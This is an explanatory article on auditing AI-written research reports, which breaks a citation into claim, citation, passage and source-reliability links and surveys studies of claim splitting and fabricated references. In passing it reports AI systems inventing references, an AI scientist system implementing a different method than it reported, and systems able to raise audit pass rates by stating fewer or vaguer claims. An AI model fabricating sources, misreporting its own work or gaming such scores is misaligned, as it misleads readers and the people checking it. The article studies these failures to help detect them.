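# Auditing AI-written research from claim to source: citations, supporting passages and source reliability

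## What has to hold before a citation in AI-written research can be trusted?

AI-written research is research text worded wholly or largely by an AI system. It usually includes citations in the form of links, numbered references or bibliography entries. In a human-written paper, a citation lets readers find the evidence, and most readers assume the writer has already consulted it. That assumption may be wrong for AI-written text, as may several others that readers make without noticing.

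AI-written research covers four kinds of text. Deep research agents, offered by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, are AI systems that search the web or a collection of papers over many steps and then write a long report with citations. Other programs write automated literature reviews, often from a fixed collection of academic papers. So-called AI scientist systems try to cover a whole research project, from the idea through code and experiments to the manuscript. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field, that some of the resulting papers have gone through automated or workshop-level review. Finally, some people draft their own papers with an AI system's help. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) say in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this is how invented references have reached the published record of respected venues. They argue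 that as such text becomes easier to produce, tracing which sentence rests on which passage becomes the hardest part.

### How a deep research agent comes to cite something

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, built on the company's Claude models. A lead agent (a language model that calls tools in a loop) plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan to memory, because a long session can exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. It then divides the question among several subagents, which search the web in parallel, assess the results, refine their queries and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these findings and either starts more subagents or ends the research. After the research ends, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the collected documents to find where citations belong.

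In this design the sentence comes first and the citation later. Other systems use a different order. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to browse the web through text commands, one of which copied an extract from the open page and stored it with the page's title and domain. The model then composed its answer from the question and the stored extracts. GopherCite, the system that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built at DeepMind, produces an answer and a verbatim quotation as one string, in that order:

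P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

In Menick and colleagues' method, the model has the retrieved documents in its context when it answers, but it selects a supporting quotation only after answering. They acknowledge that nothing in the method makes the quotation the actual reason for the answer. Even a well-chosen citation may therefore not show where a claim came from, so a reader has to judge it by whether the cited passage supports the claim.

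### The four links

Four things have to hold for a reader to get from a sentence to a good reason for believing it. The grounding chain is the path from the claim to its citation, to the cited passage, and then to the reliability of the source. A reader checks each link by answering one question.

1. The claim link: is the statement a checkable claim, and does it carry a citation where it needs one?
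2. The citation link: does the citation lead to a real, obtainable document, and is that document the one it names?
3. The passage link: does a passage in that document support the claim as worded?
4. The reliability link: is the document a good reason to believe what stands in the passage?

A passage supports a claim if a reader who accepts the passage would also have to accept the claim. But Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that a yes-or-no judgment is too coarse to describe the many ways an answer can draw on a text.

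An invented example shows how each link can break. Suppose that a report on hospital management contains the sentence "The scheme cut waiting times by 30%", followed by a link. In the sound version, the link opens an evaluation by a public audit office with no stake in the scheme. The office compared hospitals inside and outside the scheme and concluded that it had reduced average waits by 30%. (The scheme and all the documents here are made up.)

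The claim link fails if someone deletes the link but leaves the sentence. The evaluation still exists and the sentence is as true as before, but the reader has no way to get from the sentence to the evaluation.

The claim might instead cite "Final Evaluation of the Outpatient Scheme, Department of Health, 2024". The title and publisher sound right, but the department never produced any such report. The citation link has failed because the reference is fabricated. A fabricated reference arguably leaves the reader worse off than no citation, because it passes for evidence until somebody tries to open it.

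In another version, the link opens a real document, the department's plan for the scheme. The department certainly knew what it was planning, and the plan's paragraph on waiting times includes the 30% figure. But the passage link fails because 30% is the target for the end of the second year. The plan was written before the scheme began, so it can't show that waiting times fell.

In the last case, the citation leads to a brochure from the firm that sold the scheme's booking software. The brochure states that the scheme cut waiting times by 30%. The document is real and the wording matches, but the firm gives no method and profits if readers believe the figure, so the reliability link fails. A hurried reader who opens each source and searches for "30%" would accept both the plan and the brochure.

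The order of the links matters because an auditor needs the citation to find the document, and the document to read the passage. An auditor who finds a fabricated reference has learned nothing about the passage link or the reliability link, and should leave those entries blank instead of counting them as failures. If a document is behind a paywall, the verdict is "unresolved", which is neither a pass nor a failure. Finding a good source elsewhere repairs the report, but the original citation still counts as broken.

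### Groundedness and truth

The four questions don't cover whether the claim is true, which is probably what readers care about most. Ding and colleagues distinguish factuality, whether a claim is true, from attribution, whether the cited evidence entails it. Having such evidence is commonly called groundedness. A grounded claim can still be false, and a true claim can be ungrounded.

In the version with the fabricated government report, waiting times really did fall by 30%. The claim is true even though the citation doesn't support it, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the fake reference that waits did not fall.

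A claim can also be false when all four links hold. Suppose the audit office's analysts measured a fall of 20%, but a typing error turned it into 30% in the published document. The claim carries a citation, the citation leads to the right document, the passage states the claim outright, and the audit office usually gets such figures right. Checking the chain would not catch the error; someone would have to redo the analysis or compare it with other data. The intact chain still gives the reader reasonable grounds to believe the claim at the time, and it identifies where a correction would appear. Once the office publishes that correction, the old document is no longer a good reason to believe the figure, so an auditor's verdict on the reliability link holds only for the date it was made.

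*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle financial requests, also distinguishes between whether a claim is supported and whether it is true. An auditor first checks whether the record of the agent's run, including what its tools returned, supports the whole substance of a claim and its main qualifiers. If that evidence is insufficient or conflicting, the auditor looks further, and refutes the claim only with evidence that contradicts it for the same period. Without such evidence, the claim stays unverified. If a tool returned a wrong number and the agent copied it, the claim still counts as grounded. The benchmark calls a claim "hallucinated" only if it is both ungrounded and refuted. This seems a fair way to decide whether the model was at fault, but it is less useful to the report's reader, because a wrong number is just as wrong whether it came from a bad source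 or the model made it up.

A quotation can support a false answer, as Menick and colleagues found when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Raters judged the answers with their quotations for plausibility and support, and without them for truth. They found most of the answers plausible and supported, but also found that most were not true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters accepted the answer as supported.

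This example is less clear-cut than it looks. The raters' instructions required enough evidence to convince them that the whole answer was true, and a slogan hardly meets that standard. Under the strict definition of support, the passage supports a claim about advertising but neither supports nor contradicts the claim about wings, so the passage link fails. Menick and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to metaphor, satire and fiction, edge cases that their training data had not covered.

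Their other explanation points to a problem that is harder to fix. If the system finds no page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, and it must quote a source, it can't support the true answer. Some true claims have no ready source, and a rule that rewards only quotable answers makes a system less likely to give them.

### Why each link needs its own verdict

A single score for "citation quality" would be simpler to report. The trouble is that the links break for largely unrelated reasons.

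A missing citation is a drafting fault in which the system wrote a claim and no later step matched it to a document. A fabricated reference occurs when a model generates a bibliographic entry the way it generates any other text, from what such entries tend to look like. A system that copies the title and domain from a page it has opened, as Nakano and colleagues' system did, should rarely have that problem.

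The passage link can fail because of how search works. Retrieval systems commonly represent texts as points in a mathematical space, with texts on similar topics close together, and return the documents nearest to the query. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of the claim "Treatment X reduces symptom Y". A search of this kind finds papers that mention both, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it does not, or study something else. Rasheed and colleagues also describe ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, which planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A search could similarly confuse the plan for the invented hospital scheme with the audit of its results, since both concern the same scheme, outcome and figure.

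The reliability of cited sources depends on which sources a system prefers. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of the company's agents kept choosing content farms, sites that publish pages designed to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. Reading the passages more carefully would not have helped, since a content farm may well contain a sentence that supports the agent's claim exactly. Perhaps for this reason, Anthropic's rubric for grading reports lists citation accuracy and source quality as separate items.

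Fixing one link therefore does not necessarily fix the next. When GopherCite is quoting, it can only output text that appears word for word in the retrieved document, so it cannot invent a quotation, but the quotation may still be irrelevant. Asked on which day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", the system answered with a full date in March 1977 and accurately quoted some lines of verse that contain no date. In that version, Menick and colleagues also passed documents to the model without filtering out untrustworthy sources.

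The evidence that settles each question differs too, and so does the repair.

| Link | What an auditor has to look at | Repair when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim link | The report alone | Add a citation, or cut the statement |
| Citation link | The document or a catalogue record, compared with the details in the citation | Correct the entry, or remove it and look for a real source |
| Passage link | The text of the document, including what surrounds the passage | Reword the claim to fit the passage, or find a passage that supports it |
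| Reliability link | Facts from outside the passage: who produced the document, by what method, with what interest | Replace the source, or name it openly in the sentence |

The claim citing the hospital plan can be fixed by changing the verb, so that it says the scheme "aimed to cut" waiting times by 30%. The claim citing the brochure needs a better source. An auditor who recorded only "bad citation" for both would leave out the information needed to fix them.

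Checking a claim in four separate steps takes longer than checking it once, and the boundaries between the steps can shift with the claim's wording. If the report's sentence becomes "The vendor claims a 30% cut", the same brochure is an excellent source, because it shows directly what the vendor claims. The auditor therefore has to settle the exact claim before judging either the passage or the document.

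### Where the idea comes from

Citation checking is much older than AI-written research. In *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?*, de Lacey, Record and Wade (1985) examined six medical journals from January 1984. They distinguished misquotations of the original author from mistakes in the reference itself, and classed a reference mistake as major if it kept a reader from identifying the source at once. These two kinds of error correspond closely to failures in the passage link and the citation link, respectively.

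Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies of quotation errors, allowing for differences in how each had identified errors. The error rate also depends on the denominator. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* corrects earlier studies that divided the number of quotation errors by the number of references but reported the result as a percentage of quotations. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covered 46 studies and defined a quotation error as a reference that does not support the authors' claim, which leaves open whether the cited study was itself sound.

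A citation audit starts with evidence the writer has already named, whereas research on fact verification, as Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, starts with a claim, retrieves evidence for it, and sometimes classifies how the two relate. They proposed a standard for checking a statement against evidence that has already been named, called "attributable to identified sources". The system must supply a statement s together with some part P of a collection of documents. The statement passes if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", reading s as of a given time. In their example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. It passes even though the passage gives his date of birth and the month of the album's release but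 not his age, because the arithmetic is easy.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the source, P, is right, and left its quality to other, complementary measures. In the same month, Nakano and colleagues published a procedure that did assess source quality. Contractors comparing two answers first rated the trustworthiness of the references each answer relied on, then marked how well each claim was supported. The two ratings were not fully separate, because a claim counted as supported only if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average, and training used only the final overall preference.

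By 2026, the debate had moved from single answers to whole reports. Rasheed and colleagues proposed judging deep research agents on provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort, but did not list source reliability as a separate criterion. Ding and colleagues include it in their description of the agents' grounding chain as "claim, citation, source passage, and reliability of the source itself", and add that no current benchmark audits this chain from end to end.

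## What counts as one claim, and which claims need a citation?

An audit starts by turning the text into a list of claims, each a single checkable statement that a reader can understand on its own. A language model usually does this work, in five steps.

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Split each sentence into single statements.
3. Restore the context each statement needs. "It fell by half" has to say what fell, where and over what period.
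4. Drop what nobody could check, such as advice, questions and expressions of enthusiasm.
5. Decide which of the remaining claims need a citation.

The second step looks clerical, but it can change the result of the whole audit.

### One sentence, three pass rates

Suppose the report on the invented hospital scheme contains this sentence: "The outpatient scheme, launched in 2021, cut average waits by 30% and missed appointments by half, mainly through text reminders." It cites the audit office's evaluation. The office confirmed the launch date and the fall in waits, but found that missed appointments fell by only a quarter. It also could not separate the effect of the reminders from that of some extra clinics.

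| Unit | Claims | Claims the evaluation supports | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Four statements: the launch date, the 30%, the half, the reminders as main cause | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| The same four plus five smaller ones: a scheme existed, it served outpatients, it sent text reminders, average waits fell, missed appointments fell | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The report and the source are the same in all three rows. The five extra statements are true but add almost no information, and they raise the pass rate by making the two errors a smaller share of the total. Splitting can also lower the rate. If the sentence had wrongly named five hospitals as members of the scheme, splitting it would have turned one failure into five. Pass rates from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same unit.

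Leaving the sentence whole is also risky, because a judge model may not apply the strict reading in the first row. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting compound claims, addresses the case in which evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third. A model that scores the claim in one pass can let the two supported parts outweigh the contradicted one. Splitting the claim helps only if the verdicts are then combined strictly, and the paper describes two ways to combine them. Under a majority vote, the two supported parts would still outweigh the third. Under the strict rule, a single refuted part refutes the whole claim, and a single uncertain part leaves it uncertain.

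### From atomic facts to checkable claims

Many current methods build on *FActScore* (2023), which scores long answers by their "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. One language model splits the text into these facts, and another checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. *FActScore* checks facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

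*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, every fact has equal weight, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. All three fit research reports poorly. In the hospital sentence, for example, the formula gives the launch date the same weight as the cause of the improvement, but a manager deciding whether to copy the scheme cares far more about the cause.

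Checking facts one at a time can also miss an error in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes facts about different people named Dick Hanley. The paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each atomic fact, but it misleads readers into thinking the facts describe one person.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected to the assumption that every claim in a text can be proved true or false, because most kinds of writing mix facts with suggestions and opinions. Their method, VeriScore, extracts and checks only the verifiable claims. Human evaluators found the claims it extracted more sensible than those from competing methods across eight writing tasks. Song and colleagues also scored 16 models and found that a model's result on one task, such as writing biographies, did not necessarily carry over to another,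 so a pass rate measured on biographies is weak evidence of how a model will perform on literature reviews.

Later work examined how well methods split text into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) judges an extraction method by whether the original text entails each claim, whether the claims cover everything checkable in the text, and whether each claim keeps the context that affects its verdict. The paper also introduces Claimify, an extraction method that flags ambiguity it cannot resolve from context. The hospital sentence is ambiguous because "mainly through text reminders" might explain only the fall in missed appointments, or the fall in waits as well. A splitter that picks one reading may attribute to the report a claim its writer did not make. In the paper's tests, the original text entailed 99% of the claims Claimify extracted.

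In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), human annotators judge the pieces a claim is split into for verifiability, coherence, clarity, completeness and uniqueness. The paper's example of a useless piece is "2025 is a date", which raises the score because it is true and any judge would pass it.

Splitting an answer into claims sometimes introduces errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, but 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which scores answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 segments (9%). In five of them the meaning had shifted slightly, which is the kind of error an auditor is least likely to notice. Correcting the 11 segments changed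 their scores by 0.07 on average and the average over all 120 by 0.006. Splitting errors therefore probably matter little to a system's overall score. They matter more to the verdict on a particular claim, because an auditor could tell a writer that a sentence is wrong after checking a claim the sentence didn't make.

### Finer is not always better

A small unit is easy to check but tends to lose the conditions under which it holds. Shortening "waits fell by 30% in hospitals that ran the scheme for a full year" to "waits fell by 30%" makes the claim broader, and a source that supports the original may not support the shorter version. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) argues that neither very small nor very large units are ideal. One variant it tests rechecks each atomic fact with the full claim in view. *TriQua* (2026) builds the context into the unit. Its basic fact is a triple (a subject, a relation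 and an object, as in "scheme, cut, waits"), with qualifiers such as time, place or condition attached to the triple they limit.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, go further and keep the whole sentence. They argue that splitting sentences introduces errors and produces units that don't match how people read. Their system, eTracer, compares every sentence of an answer with every sentence of its sources and labels each pair: +1 if the source sentence supports the answer sentence, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it is irrelevant. An answer sentence can receive both +1 and −1 labels, so it doesn't have to be judged simply as supported or contradicted.

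The system reads the whole answer at once, and restricting what it can relate gives a rough idea of how much context helps. When Chu and colleagues stopped it from relating the sentences of an answer to one another, its accuracy score fell from 82.4 to 79.5 out of 100. They suggest that this was because it could no longer link pronouns to the things they stood for. The score fell much further, to 66.5, when they hid the source sentences from one another.

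They also tested how such labels affect readers' decisions, using correct human annotations instead of the system's output. Thirty people decided whether to accept each sentence of an answer. When the sources contained a contradiction, people rejected the sentence 27.9% of the time if they saw the bare documents, 23.4% if the supporting sentences were highlighted, and 51.9% if the contradicting sentences were highlighted as well. The small drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could be chance, but highlighting only the supporting sentences brought no visible gain.

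This is decent evidence that pinpointing support alone doesn't make readers more critical. It doesn't show that sentences are a better unit than atomic claims, because both kinds of highlighting worked sentence by sentence. Chu and colleagues rely on earlier papers for that part of the argument. When auditing research text, single statements with their qualifiers attached seem better for finding faults, since a fault is usually in one part of a sentence. Whole sentences are still better for showing the result to a reader.

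### Which sentences does a closing citation cover?

The auditor then has to match each claim with its citation. This is easy when every sentence has its own citation, but writers often put a single one at the end of a paragraph, and the auditor has to decide how many of the paragraph's sentences it covers.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote a parser that extracts links and numbered references from a report's formatting code without using a language model. The parser treats each sentence as a claim. When a citation ends a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Onweller and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that language models commonly use one reference for several related claims. A judge model then scores each pair of sentence and citation separately.

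The rule is convenient, and often right. But take this invented paragraph, in which only the last sentence carries a citation, again to the audit office's evaluation:

"Waits have risen across the country since 2019. The outpatient scheme combined text reminders with shared booking. In its first year, average waits at participating hospitals fell by 30%."

The evaluation describes the scheme and reports the 30% figure. It contains nothing about national waits since 2019, and the writer may not have meant to cite it for that sentence.

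| Rule | Sentences counted as cited | Sentence and citation pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Backward rule | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| A citation covers only its own sentence | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Under the backward rule, the paragraph appears fully cited and the opening sentence's missing citation is recorded as a bad one, so a fault in the claim link is counted as a failure of the passage link. The narrower rule has the opposite bias. It gives a perfect pass rate but leaves two sentences uncited, one of which the evaluation would have supported. An auditor can limit these errors by marking which citations appear in a sentence and which it inherits, and by giving a pass rate for each group. Without separate rates, nobody can tell how many of the failures in Onweller and colleagues' results come from the models and how many from the rule.

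Scoring each pair of sentence and citation separately also causes problems. The parser expands a range such as "1 to 3" into three references, so a sentence citing that range becomes three pairs. If a sentence compares waiting times at two hospitals and cites a report on each, neither report alone supports the comparison, and a strict judge fails both pairs even though the reports together support the sentence.

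*EvidenT* (2026), which tests assistants that answer from company documents, instead treats the text before each citation as the cited statement. That may be reasonable for measuring how well citations trace back to their documents, but it leaves out any uncited claim after the last citation.

*TRACER* (2026) avoids guessing by having the model write each sentence together with a record of the tool step behind it, the evidence from that step and the way the evidence relates to the sentence. For each item in the record, a verifier checks three things, each scored 1 or 0:

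item validity = (the tool step exists) × (the source is authentic) × (the stated relation supports the sentence)

A single zero invalidates the item, and a single invalid item reduces the whole answer's traceability score to zero. This works for someone who controls the system that writes the answer. An auditor who receives a finished report still has to choose a rule and should state it next to the results.

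### What should back a claim

Not every claim needs a document behind it. A research report contains at least four kinds of claim, and each needs different backing.

| What should back the claim | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| A document | "The audit office found a 30% fall in average waits." | A citation to the evaluation |
| The system's own data or code | "A reanalysis of the hospital records gives a fall of 27%." | The data, the code and a record of the run |
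| An inference from several claims | "The scheme would probably work in smaller hospitals." | Backing for each claim it rests on, and the reasoning |
| Common knowledge | "Hospitals keep records of appointments." | Nothing |

Citation coverage is the share of claims needing a citation that have one, so it depends on which claims the auditor decides need one. If six of a report's ten claims have citations and all ten need them, coverage is 60%. If the auditor decides that three of the uncited claims are common knowledge, coverage rises to six out of seven, or 86%. What counts as common knowledge also depends on the audience, because a statement that every cardiologist knows may be new to a hospital manager. Requiring a source for every sentence, as *TRACER*'s format does, avoids disputes over which claims need one, but it also requires citations for things nobody doubts.

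Claims backed by a system's own work are the hardest to trace, since the evidence is scattered over code, settings and logs that may have changed several times before the report was written. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, describe Xcientist, an AI scientist system designed to keep those pieces together. It stores the source passages behind each idea. Before each stage it fixes what the stage has to deliver and which checks the output must pass, and it keeps failed checks and repairs on record. An auditor can then test three relations:

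- Evidence to idea: the cited source really contains the finding, under the conditions the report gives.
- Idea to implementation: the code that ran is the method the report describes.
- Experiment to claim: the completed experiments justify the claim's scope, certainty and explanation.

The second relation has no counterpart in ordinary citation checking. In runs of an earlier system, AI-Scientist-v2, Wang and colleagues found that the system had proposed one method as an addition to an existing model but implemented it as a replacement for that model. The measured score was real, but it came from the replacement rather than the proposed method.

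The third relation often fails when a claim is about causes. Xcientist's final design for a memory system raised a measure of agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391. Some of the tests that remove one component at a time were missing, so the records support the claim that the whole system improved, but not every claim about which component was responsible. The claim about text reminders in the hospital sentence has the same problem.

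Wang and colleagues sort claims into supported, drifted (the evidence contradicts the claim) and unverifiable (the records don't allow a decision). Their headline rate combines drifted and unverifiable claims, which blurs a useful distinction, but they also publish the separate counts. Across three research tasks and all three relations, Xcientist had 3 drifted and 26 unverifiable verdicts out of 362, while three rival systems together had 14 drifted and 172 unverifiable out of 344. Half of the rivals' claims therefore couldn't be judged against their evidence, but proven mismatches were uncommon in all four systems. Xcientist is the team's own system, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap.

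The records needed for such an audit are often unavailable. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but found the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

Accuracy also seems to differ between the kinds of claim. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI scientist system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. The system analyzes a dataset and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which each statement cites either a publication or a code notebook. The developers took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by origin. Outside scientists then tried to confirm each statement by their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers the system had cited.

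| Origin of the statement | Share rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

These percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 synthesis statements, a 95% interval for synthesis would run from about 36% to 77%, even if the statements were a random sample. A lower percentage for synthesis is still plausible, because a synthesis statement goes beyond any single paper or notebook, and Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable even when they are not.

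The raters did not see the cited evidence, so these figures measure whether statements were accurate, not whether the citations supported them. They still suggest starting an audit with the inferences, which were rated least accurate. An auditor who checks only sentences with a single cited document would skip them.

### Claims that never reach the list

Every later check relies on the list of claims, so a claim missing from the list is never checked. *FActScore*'s formula has this weakness. It measures the proportion of stated facts that are right, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer.

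Vague wording has much the same effect. Suppose a report makes 20 specific claims and its sources support 14 of them, a pass rate of 70%. If the system rewrites the other six as vague statements like "the scheme brought real benefits for patients", a filter for verifiable claims discards all six and the pass rate rises to 100%. The reader gains nothing and loses six statements that someone could have shown to be unsupported. Without a filter, a lenient judge might pass the vague versions, since almost any favorable evaluation of the scheme would mention some benefit.

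Raters in the Kosmos study could at first mark a statement "unsure". When they did so because the statement was malformed or incomplete, the developers clarified it or added information and asked for a definite verdict. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but readers of the report have only the original wording.

When the right answer is known in advance, a scoring rule can penalize answers that avoid the question. *TRACER* multiplies its traceability score by whether the final answer is correct, so an evasive answer scores zero even if it is well sourced. Open-ended research reports have no answer key. The nearest substitute is to publish, beside the pass rate, how many claims the auditor extracted and how many were dropped as vague or uncheckable. If a system improves its pass rate by saying less, the first number will fall or the second will rise. Neither number will reflect evidence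 that the report never mentions.

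## Does the cited work exist, and is it the work the citation names?

Once a claim has a citation, the auditor checks whether it leads to the work it names. This is the easiest of the four links to check with a program. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) point out in *Phantom References* that judging a technical statement often takes an expert, whereas a reference either leads to a real work with compatible authors or it doesn't. Several teams have run this check on very large collections of papers, and their counts of fabricated references differ widely.

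### Six ways a citation can fail

The table lists the failures from easiest to hardest to settle, using invented documents about the hospital scheme as examples. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a publisher assigns to a publication.

| Failure | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead link | The audit office has reorganized its website, and the old address of its evaluation returns an error | A search for the title, or an archived copy |
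| Blocked or paywalled page | A journal article on the scheme opens at a payment form | A catalogue record confirms that the article exists; the passage stays unresolved until someone gets access |
| Fabricated reference | The "Final Evaluation" that the department never produced | A search of catalogues and of the department's own publications |
| Real work, wrong details | The audit office's evaluation, with the wrong year and the department as author | A comparison with the document, field by field |
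| Mixture of two real works | The evaluation's title with the authors and DOI of an article on text reminders | Separate searches for the title and the DOI |
| Page changed since the writer cited it | A web page gave the fall in waits as 30% in March and gives it as 20% now | A dated copy from March |

A dead link is weak evidence of fabrication, because the web addresses of real documents change. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) propose a checking routine for people who mark dissertations. The routine immediately flags a reference if its link is dead or its DOI doesn't resolve, but Ali and Elawady recommend that a person review the flag before anyone rejects the reference.

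A page that has changed since it was cited is harder to catch because the link still works. An auditor who finds 20% where the report has 30% may wrongly conclude that the writer misquoted the page. Only a copy saved at the time of citing can settle the question, and there may not be one.

A fabricated reference can also have a working DOI. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health and found that 35 of its 176 references were fabricated. Of the fabricated references, 33 had DOIs, and 21 of those DOIs were valid but led to unrelated articles. A program that checks only whether a DOI resolves would have accepted all 21.

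Partly wrong references can fool readers who know the field. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, *Nature*, 2026) describes how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac noticed these errors because the work was his own.

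### Why models invent references from memory

A language model that writes a reference from memory doesn't look anything up. It produces the reference piece by piece, each time choosing something likely to come next. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces invented references to a training objective that favors plausible text over accurate text, and to later training that penalizes "I don't know" and rewards confident answers. The likely continuation is probably correct for a famous work, because its reference appeared many times in the training data, but for an obscure work the model may have learned only what references in that field look like.

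Linardon and colleagues' results fit that account. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller literatures. Fabrication was already common in the first ChatGPT models. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) report that 51% of the 732 references examined in six earlier studies were fabricated.

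*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and checked 69,557 citations. None of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation when the prompt didn't ask for one. The paper concludes that fabrication is induced by the request and not intrinsic to the models. This seems generous to the models, since a model that gives no references can't invent any. A more useful finding is that keeping only the citations that at least three models agreed on raised the share of real ones from 16.5% to 95.6%. Presumably different models invent different details but remember the same well-known works. If so, the filter will also remove real but obscure papers, which are often the ones a literature review needs.

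A search tool returns the address of a page that its index has already visited, and the agent copies that address into the report. Most links in deep research reports therefore open, and when one fails, the page has usually been removed or changed. The agent can still mistype an address or add a reference from memory. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which a leading model without retrieval fabricated most of the biomedical papers it cited, while a model that retrieved papers first did not. The paper's own assistant, which answers from a research group's collection, fabricated no citations to that collection when tested with 300 references to nonexistent papers.

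Search has not eliminated the problem, though. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the steepest rise in non-existent references from mid-2024. They suggest that research assistants that cite live web pages may have contributed, but they did not test this, and it is hard to reconcile with the mechanism just described. Naddaf and Quill describe how errors can also arise without search, when an author in a hurry asks a model to format a finished reference list and does not notice that it has rewritten titles and changed DOIs.

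### How a detector works

Most detectors follow roughly the same procedure.

1. Parse the entry into authors, title, journal or publisher, year and DOI.
2. Look up the DOI and the title in bibliographic databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed.
3. Compare the record with the entry, allowing for small differences.
4. Search the web for works that the databases lack.
5. Send whatever is left to a person.

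Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a detector of this kind and a collection of references to test it on. Their rule for the third step multiplies five comparisons, each scored 1 or 0:

consistency = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

A single mismatch makes the product zero, and the detector labels the reference fake. Titles of academic works have to match closely, but authors' names may vary in form, and the year and venue may differ somewhat because a preprint often appears in a journal later. To save searches, the detector also accepts an entry if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.92 with that of an entry it has already verified (1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction). This shortcut looks risky, because an entry with one altered word in the title might also score above 0.92.

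It is generally hard to decide how closely a cited title must match a real one. In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues give the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which is probably a careless shortening of a much longer real title on the same subject. A strict comparison would classify it as fabricated, but a loose one would accept an invented title that resembles a real one. Google's Gemini missed one of the ten non-existent references that Ali and Elawady planted among 100 citations in this way, while Anthropic's Claude caught all ten. Ali and Elawady do not report how many of the 80 untouched citations either model flagged by mistake, so their pilot does not show whether the models were too strict.

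The fourth step matters most for documents outside the academic databases. In the hospital example, Crossref might have no record of the audit office's real evaluation, just as it has none of the department's invented one, so the first two steps might not distinguish them.

### Where false alarms come from

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, show how much work lies between a flag and a confirmed fabrication. They took 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 and matched them against the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society. Among the references with a match, they examined 828 whose authors seemed not to fit the record:

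| What they found | References |
|---|---|
| The library's data was garbled, but the printed reference was fine | 229 |
| Authors missing, added, reordered or possibly invented | 225 |
| An acceptable variant of a real reference | 188 |
| A committee or working-group report, which people cite in many ways | 150 |
| A typing error or an odd substitute for "et al." | 36 |

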